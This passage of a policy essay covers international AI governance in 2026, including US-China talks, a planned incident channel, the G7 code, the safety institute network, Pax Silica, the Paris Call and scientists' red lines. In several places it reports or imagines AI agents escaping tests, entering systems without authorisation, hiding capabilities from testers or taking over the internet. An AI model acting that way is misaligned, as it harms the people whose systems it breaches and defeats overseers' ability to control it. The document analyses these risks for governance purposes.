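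The American and Chinese accounts use different terms for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, and named the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing continued to write "artificial intelligence", for example in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

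The name could matter. If "super intelligence" had the meaning researchers give it, an ordinary model shutting down a hospital would not count as an "SI incident". Neither government can want that, but they will need to define what the channel covers.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xie Feng, China's ambassador, said at the same event that joint efforts to improve AI governance were indispensable, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported. But only the American side has publicly put testing on the agenda. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list it among the subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI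 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Shenzhen: the written record and Bessent's account

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. According to China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". China's foreign ministry did not mention any limits on military systems.

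The report of a military understanding comes from Bessent, who had travelled with Trump. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement.

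Bessent described the understanding in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

If a general orders an attack by 500 drones that then choose their own targets, the attack is allowed under the third version because a human launched the operation, but not under the first, because the drones make hundreds of military decisions without a human. According to volny.centrum.cz, the American government has not explained whether approving a whole operation is enough or a commander must confirm each strike.

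A human who confirms every strike may still exercise little judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He fears that commanders on either side could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a conflict, which makes it hard to say which decisions most need a human.

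The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the nuclear one of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker. The American side says the presidents agreed on a principle, while Beijing has published only a more general one. Bessent had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. China's published wording is compatible with his account, because "human control" could include military decisions, but does not confirm it.

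### Whether the November session took place

The presidents' meeting was not a session of the new dialogue. United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next session and that preparations were under way within the trade consultations. It is unclear whether the session took place. Confirmation would most likely come in a notice from the Chinese commerce ministry, which announced the result of separate farm-trade talks the day after they ended on 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

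### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes from the test and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in the United States. Without any contact, they may conclude that the American government ordered it, and their own government may retaliate. With a working channel, events could go like this:

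1. The company notices what its agent has done and reports it to the US government.
2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell China.
3. If it is, they send an alert that says what happened, states that the government did not order it, and gives the technical details that the hospital needs to block the agent.
4. A duty officer in Beijing acknowledges the alert, passes it to the people defending the hospital and asks questions.
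5. Both sides confirm that the attack has stopped, and the Americans later explain the cause.

China could also start the process by asking whether the attack came from an American system. This may be just as useful, because the victim will sometimes notice the attack first.

Each step needs rules, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. American law only partly requires this. California would probably require the hospital case to be reported within 24 hours, but it might allow 15 days for an agent that quietly broke into a Chinese database, and an alert that late would do little to prevent a misunderstanding.

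The threshold in the second step is the hardest to settle. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown.

In June 2026, during a test, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required an alert, while Chan's probably would not have. A lower threshold gives more warning but requires governments to admit to many more embarrassing mistakes.

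Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to announce an attack it has ordered. It could still use the channel to deny responsibility if, for example, criminals used one of its companies' models in an attack, although the other side would have to decide whether to believe the denial. Sisson thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

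Very little of this has a public answer from either government:

| Question | What experts suggest | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo), or serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | A "serious incident", without a definition |
| Who sends it? | Technical staff in an AI safety institute or a new regulator (Triolo) | Either government, but no named office |
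| Who receives it? | Similar staff on the other side, and both leaders if nuclear command is affected (Sisson) | Nothing |
| What happens next? | No settled proposal | Nothing |

The White House also gave no date for opening the channel, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, a weaker commitment than the September promise to establish one. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

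### The hotline of 1963

Some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on that link in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when their leaders' messages had taken hours to arrive. Despite the nickname, the link carried written messages, at first by teleprinter, because these are harder to misunderstand and give the reader time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship, since Moscow might otherwise have taken the flights for an attack.

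The 1963 agreement specified the equipment, the cable route and who paid for what. It set no threshold for using the line and hardly needed one, because the leaders decided for themselves when to write. An engineer at an AI company will usually know about an incident long before any president does, so someone has to tell engineers which incidents to report.

The Americans and Soviets added a rule of this kind only in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The United States and China could proceed in the same order, naming an office at each end and beginning to test the line now, then negotiating the threshold later.

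A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That was a political decision, and hourly tests of the line would not have changed it. Technical staff may be easier to keep talking during a crisis than ministers, because a duty officer who answers a call does not appear to be making a concession.

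### What Beijing wants from the talks

Asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the UN should remain the main channel and described the talks with the United States as one important pathway, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position is consistent with China's support for the UN's capacity-building network. It also suits China's interests, since the United States is more isolated at the UN than in bilateral talks.

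Guo also connected the talks to a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The *Financial Times*, as cited by United Daily News, reported that Chinese officials had wanted the trade truce to last until the end of Trump's term, while the Americans had offered six months. So Beijing seems to value AI talks partly because they give the two governments another reason to keep dealing with each other, whatever the talks achieve on AI.

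Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain "under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and he repeated this in Shenzhen. His government has not yet explained how it would ensure such control or what it would ask of American companies.

China's silence on Bessent's military principle has several possible explanations. Beijing may not want to restrict its armed forces, Bessent may have made a general exchange sound like an agreement, or China may prefer to negotiate on military AI with more countries present. A joint statement with the Netherlands offers some evidence for the last explanation. In it, China supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site elbalad.news, citing the *South China Morning Post*. But this support commits China to little while the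 UN talks on autonomous weapons remain stalled.

Beijing also left the dispute over chips out of its account of the Shenzhen meeting, although it had threatened countermeasures two days earlier. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the omission was unsurprising because Beijing wanted to emphasise the general direction of the relationship. In September the Americans had likewise kept export controls out of the AI discussion. Both governments can therefore discuss incidents without first settling their dispute over chips.

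### Can two rivals do more than a summit?

The first argument for narrow talks is that an agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. Two governments can also work on a single practical problem, whereas 87 countries in Delhi could agree only on a text that did not mention risk. And the two presidents have given the talks their attention three times in one year.

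An incident channel is also a good first subject because neither side has to slow down and risk its position in the race. Sharing a warning is somewhat embarrassing and may reveal a few technical details, but it reduces the chance of a conflict that neither side wants. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. If officials examined the same failed tests as part of that conversation, each side might become more confident that the other took the danger seriously. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise say in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking".

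So far, though, the case for the talks rests mostly on what they could achieve. They have produced a plan for a channel, one session within a trade negotiation and a principle that only one side has described, while the summit series has produced testing institutes, a scientific report and safety frameworks that became law in some places. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

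#### Nobody can check compliance

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the military understanding. This is a serious weakness, because an inspector who examined a drone could not know whether its software would still ask for human permission the next day. Leaders may well comply in large operations anyway, since they have their own reasons to keep control of them. But an unverified promise is worth little in fast battles, where the temptation to break it is greatest because waiting for a human could mean losing.

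The objection is much weaker for the incident channel. If an American AI agent attacks a Chinese hospital, Chinese investigators can compare the American alert with what they find on the hospital's computers. A government could still hide an accident that stayed inside one of its laboratories. Such accidents may provide the most important warnings about loss of control, but they are the least likely to start a conflict between the two countries.

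#### The new chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rules, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was leading the talks on shared risks at the same time.

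Bessent saw no contradiction, saying that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. States can compete and still warn each other about accidents, as Washington and Moscow did. Chip controls may even reduce the danger if they slow a less careful developer.

But the controls make an agreement on restraint harder. Each new one gives Chinese leaders another reason to suspect that an American proposal to slow down is really meant to preserve the American lead. Beijing could also retaliate by suspending the dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new rules, which suggests that China did not want to do that in November.

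#### Trump's speech at APEC

Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". On 19 November he told Fox News that he and Xi wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

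These statements are easiest to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to rules from international bodies and would accept some that he negotiates himself. If so, his speech hurts Guterres's framework much more than the talks with China. But "anything to control or stifle" also covers a bilateral limit on frontier models, and in September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His statements are compatible with an alert channel but probably not with a binding limit on development.

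#### The other countries

Most of the world has no part in these talks. In the Australian incident, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about an American model inside its systems. It also would not help Barbados if an agent hacked one of its banks. Elbalad.news quoted an economist at a Beijing university as saying that European countries do not want to be left out of discussions on governing AI.

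Other governments could reasonably fear that the two powers will decide what counts as an acceptable risk without consulting them. For an alert channel, this concern is fairly simple to address. Once Washington and Beijing agree on a definition of a serious incident and a standard form for reporting one, they could publish both and let others use them, perhaps through the UN. The concern would be harder to address for an agreement on limits, because people everywhere would bear the remaining risk.

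Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they lead to institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. For the incident channel, that would mean announcing in Miami which office in each country will run it and when the first test message will be sent.

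## Smaller groups of governments: the G7, the safety institutes and Pax Silica

Several groups of governments working on AI are larger than the two-country talks but much smaller than the UN. Small groups have fewer positions to reconcile, and their members may share information they would not show to everyone, but such groups exclude most countries.

| Group | Members | Began its work on AI safety or supply | Main work |
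|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | 2023 | A code of conduct for developers |
| Network of safety institutes | Government testing bodies, mostly from rich democracies | 2024 | Comparable ways to test models |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the US | December 2025 | Supplies of chips and minerals |
| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | November 2026 | Testing, incident reports and accountability |

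The United States belongs to all of these except the Paris Call. China, as far as the published lists show, belongs to none.

### The G7's code of conduct

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, during Japan's presidency and just after ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government. Before the end of the year, they had a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. According to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, the code calls for companies to test for biological threats, invest in cybersecurity and safety research, respect intellectual property and check whether a model could replicate itself.

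The G7 could move this fast partly because the Americans had already done much of the work. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had made to Biden. With only seven governments negotiating, the G7 turned a domestic US deal into an international text within months.

On 23 December 2024, Italy, which held the G7 presidency that year, announced that the members had finished designing a scheme for companies to report on whether they follow the code. The OECD runs it. CISAC's *Sommet de Paris 2025 pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle*, a statement on the Paris summit published by an association of authors' societies, presents the scheme as a way to verify compliance. That overstates what it does, because companies decide whether to take part and then describe their own practices. The reports are still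 useful because journalists, investors and a company's own staff can hold it to its public claims, such as a claim that it tests for biological risks.

The G7 leaders soon lost interest in the code. In June 2025 they met in Kananaskis, Canada, and issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, according to Kraus, never mentions the word "safety". He attributes much of the change to the Trump administration, which attacked "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas" in its AI Action Plan. The G7 code was an obvious target because it touches on misinformation, diversity and climate change. But Kraus notes that France, Germany and Italy had opposed European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election. France wanted to protect Mistral, a new French AI company.

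In May 2026, around a meeting of their digital ministers, the G7 members updated the reporting scheme. France hosted the leaders at Évian from 15 to 17 June, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Tanner and colleagues. American objections could explain this, or the leaders may have regarded the scheme as a matter for ministers. Either way, a company deciding how much effort to put into its next report had little sign that any of the leaders would read it.

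In one of their nine declarations at Évian, the G7 leaders addressed AI safety for children. They called for AI systems that suit the user's age, such as chatbots that change their language when talking to a child. They also called for joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material and for compatible national rules on these matters. So the G7 can still agree on safety rules when the subject is popular in Washington and the rules would not slow frontier development.

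France also invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders, which was new for the G7. The talks at Évian covered sharing information about incidents, and Macron took this up again in November.

*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) argues that the G7 is unusually well placed to act because it combines leading developers with governments that already cooperate on security. It suggests joint research on dangerous capabilities, coordinated disclosure by companies, shared intelligence on attacks that use AI, and common export controls, none of which would require a member to give up a competitive advantage.

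I find this convincing except on export controls, which are a way of winning the race with China and do nothing to slow it. Shamir and Khullar also describe the G7 as largely in control of the AI supply chain. That leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and understates China's role.

### What the institutes' new names changed

The American government announced an international network of AI safety institutes in the autumn of 2024. Its early members included the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan and South Korea. The network brings together the people who test models, and they can discuss methods that most diplomats would not understand.

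The two oldest institutes changed their names in 2025, when Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" and the United States chose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both still do some safety work, though more than their names changed.

The British institute announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. This narrowed its work, but the subjects it set aside have little to do with misuse or loss of control. CAISI received the new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. This is an odd task for a testing body, because it gives the staff a reason to worry about how other countries will use the test results.

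Meanwhile, CAISI's access to companies grew. Under its old name it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Agreements with five developers are a real improvement on two, but they do not guarantee that a bad result would delay a release. CAISI may also be losing influence inside the government. Trump's June order on early access to frontier models puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether CAISI would ever get to test the models that companies hand over under the order.

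The network is also now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The new name drops the word "safety", which probably makes membership easier for an American administration that distrusts the term. It is also a fair description of the most useful work the network can do.

To see why measurement needs a network, suppose that a model can break into a certain test system on one attempt in five. An institute that allows it a single attempt will see it succeed 20% of the time. Another institute allows ten attempts and counts the test as a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, it will record a success about 89% of the time, because

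1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Both have measured the same model correctly. But one government may conclude that the model is fairly harmless and the other that it is dangerous, and they could argue for months without noticing that they had asked different questions. Besides the number of attempts, testers also decide which tools the model may use, how long it may work and in which language they give it instructions.

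A few institutes can agree on such details by running the same tests side by side and looking for the cause of each difference in their results. A group of 193 governments could hardly do this work, though it could adopt what the institutes agree on. Kraus noted in August 2025 that several institutes were already working together on tests, and that the British and Canadian institutes had signed a memorandum.

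CAISI's new task makes it harder for the institutes to agree on common tests. Any member can write a common test into law and require American companies to pass it, and CAISI's staff would then have helped to create the kind of foreign rule they are supposed to resist. They could respond by keeping the common tests vague, or by making sure that the institutes adopt precise American tests.

Shared tests help each allied government judge its own companies' models. Because China is outside the network, these tests give no assurance about Chinese models except those released openly.

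### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, rare earths and AI technology among friendly countries. Its founding declaration is non-binding. India and Kazakhstan have joined.

Pax Silica gained ten signatories at its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. This brought the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement at the summit in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

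The group has started to spend money, though not much. A notice published on 1 July offered funding for three projects of between $1 million and $50 million each. One planned project is a digital platform that would certify where shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals come from, so customs officers can clear them faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first, and other members may follow.

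This is leadership in Young's structural sense. The United States has technology that other countries want, and it is using that technology to organise them. This is hardly leadership on safety, since none of the group's stated aims concerns misuse or loss of control. More reliable chip supplies will, if anything, speed up frontier development.

But Pax Silica is growing quickly because it offers what economists call a club good, a benefit that members can share while keeping outsiders out. A country that refuses to join may wait longer for its chips. A lower risk of catastrophe, by contrast, is a public good, which countries enjoy whether or not they help provide it, so a country such as Chile has less reason to contribute.

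The shipping platform could one day help with safety too. Anyone verifying a limit on frontier training would need to know where the advanced chips are, and inspectors could use a record of certified shipments to decide which data centres to visit. The platform would then have to track chips to their final owner, including after a resale, but its designers want it to speed up customs. China would also have to trust the records, but it would more likely see them, perhaps correctly, as a tool for enforcing American export controls.

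### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the meeting as continuing the contacts between political leaders and AI companies at Évian.

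The meeting ended with a declaration, published in French and English as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The full text is also in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Governments and companies signed the same document, which makes three main commitments:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and collect tools and results in a public repository.
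- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to have ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when it crosses a border.
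- They will share information about serious incidents and set up rapid alerts. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees who want to report a danger.

This is the most specific text on severe risk that a group of governments has signed since the ministers' statement in Seoul. Parts of it go further than the promises companies made in Seoul, where each company chose its own thresholds. The signatories in Paris commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The passage on cross-border damage is close to what Mottley asked for in Barbados two weeks later. The mention of internal use also matters because a model can escape its developer's control before anyone has bought it.

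The commitments have several gaps. A promise to comply with national standards requires little in a country without such standards. The signatories do not say when a developer must use its shutdown mechanism. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents "would help". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

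*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

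#### Who signed

The reported number of signatories varies by date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. Macron's higher count dates from the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, according to the news agency dpa-AFX.

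The wording also differs. In the French and Dutch versions, the participants agree that progress is urgent in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. It went online first, so it probably reproduces a slightly earlier draft, from before the word was added. None of the three commitments specifies how verification would work.

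The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November. Only five of the 20 companies behind the Seoul commitments appear on the published lists: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral missed its Seoul deadline, so its new signature gives less assurance than its first did.

Britain's signature is more interesting because Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025. This time the text covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and Britain signed even though the United States did not. That makes its 2025 complaint about national security look more sincere, although Britain now has a different prime minister, Andy Burnham.

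### Safety as a condition of market access

In Bridgetown, Macron proposed making the principles of the Paris Call a condition of market access. This would in effect turn safety into a club good, because companies would have to take precautions to gain or keep customers.

Macron has not explained how this would work, but a group of countries could do it roughly as follows:

1. Each country passes a law that covers models above a certain level of capability, whoever made them.
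2. Before selling such a model, the developer gives a national authority the results of independent tests and shows that it can shut the model down.
3. If one country's authority accepts the evidence, the others accept it too.
4. Businesses and public bodies in those countries may not buy access to a model that has not passed, and the authority can withdraw its approval after a serious incident.

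Whether a developer accepts a condition depends heavily on how many countries impose it. In an invented example, the tests and safeguards cost a developer 100, and it earns 60 in each country. If one country imposes the condition, the developer does better by leaving, because it loses only 60. If two impose it together, the developer would lose 120 by leaving, so it pays the 100 and stays. The developer can use the same test results everywhere, so most of the cost stays the same as more countries join. A third country therefore adds pressure at almost no extra cost to the company.

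It would have to require compliance, not only a signature, because a company such as Google could quickly agree to principles without changing what it does.

American opposition is probably the largest of several obstacles. Kraus describes an order Trump signed in February 2025 that threatened tariffs and other measures against foreign rules that harm or discriminate against American companies. A law that shut out Google and Meta would be an obvious case, even if it applied equally to everyone. Canada and Japan trade so much with the United States that they might give way long before an American developer did.

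France also cannot close its market on its own, because it belongs to the EU's single market and the EU would make that decision. The EU's AI Act already sets some conditions for general-purpose models. Only three of the EU's 27 members were among the nine governments on the Dutch list. Japan may not want a common condition either. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

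The condition would also hurt the countries imposing it, since their own businesses would lose access to some of the best models. The threat is more believable than if no leading developer had signed, because a French bank that could not use Google's models could buy from OpenAI or Anthropic, provided they met the condition.

Governments may also find it hard to be strict with companies they support. Shortly before the declaration, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, the company whose safety framework came last in the review by Stelling and colleagues. A Canadian authority would then have to decide whether Cohere's models were safe enough to sell.

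Denying market access works less well against open-weight models, because people can download them anyway. The law could still stop hospitals and banks from using an unapproved model, and cloud companies from hosting it, but it would not stop a criminal from running the model on his own machines.

Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by starting with their own purchases. A ministry can choose its supplier without a new law for the whole market, and health services and armed forces are large customers. The condition would cover fewer models but would be harder to portray as a trade barrier.

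Burnham wants to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews. The G20 contains nearly all of the markets that a developer could not do without. It also contains the United States and China, and because it works by consensus, either could keep a condition on market access out of the final text. If either did, Britain would have to assemble the willing countries separately.

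## Scientists, companies and campaigners

Chinese and Western scientists suggested making safety a condition of market access in Venice, more than two years before Macron raised the idea. They also suggested an international body to coordinate safety standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists could only recommend the condition, because only a state, or a bloc such as the EU, can close a market.

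### The scientists' red lines

The Venice meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial talks between senior scientists. The IDAIS website lists four meetings, and there seem to have been none since.

| Meeting | Date | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (at Ditchley Park, a nearby country house) | October 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
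| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | September 2024 | Cooperation on AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Action on misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend |

The participants include Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize; and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who has also won a Turing Award. They meet for a few days, work out a short text and decide individually whether to sign it. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements, but does not list Hinton as a signatory of the first. Participants sign in their own names, so Yao can accept a limit on AI without committing his university or the Chinese government to it.

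In Beijing the scientists agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

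The last line protects the others, since a test for dangerous abilities is worthless if the model can hide them from the testers.

These red lines are stricter than the thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks. A company whose model reaches a threshold may usually continue once it has added safeguards, whereas Noema describes the red lines as bans on developing such systems at all. To enforce the red lines, the scientists proposed in Venice that frontier developers should have to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross them. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also asks states to prepare for emergencies and support independent research on verification.

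Governments have not adopted the prohibitions in the red lines. The ministers who met in Seoul two months after the Beijing meeting, and later the signatories of the Paris Call, named many of the dangers the red lines cover but did not agree to forbid any kind of model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest by setting its own red lines, but it cannot enforce them.

It is hard to prove that the scientists caused even this much. British officials and several companies were already working on the same dangers in 2023. Bengio also takes part in the dialogues while chairing the report that governments requested at Bletchley, so he could have carried ideas between the two without any document recording it. Unlike that report, an IDAIS statement has no official link to governments, and no ministry has to respond to it.

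A government can also help by hosting scientists. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers, who produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They sorted the open problems into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. They also looked for areas where rival companies and countries would gain from sharing results. Governments can support this agenda without accepting limits on their own companies, so it is easier to agree on than red lines but does less to restrain AI development.

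The influence of unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese is even harder to trace. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. If it influenced any official result, it was most plausibly the two presidents' 2024 agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. But the American government had already made that promise about its own weapons in 2022, so it did not need the idea from academics. The talks may have helped Chinese officials get used to the idea, though there is no clear public evidence of that.

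### The employees' letter

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without permission, and people in the industry began asking governments to help them slow down.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In early August, the software developer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

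The signatories, who work at large AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this as a demand to slow AI down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) more accurately describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The employees left open when the tools should be used.

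Amodei signed the letter and OpenAI supported the effort as a company, so it was not a revolt against management either. OpenAI's statement, which the blogger Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

The employees turned to Washington because no company can build such brakes alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic had used the same reasoning in February to justify dropping its pledge to pause.

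### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the recent incidents, but more capable, could take over the internet. He gave no calculation to support this fear.

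Others called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks it would have achieved little. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could not have studied such behaviour, as they can now. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

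His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

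A company can take only the first step on its own, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Amodei conceded that parts of the second step are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The third is a task for governments.

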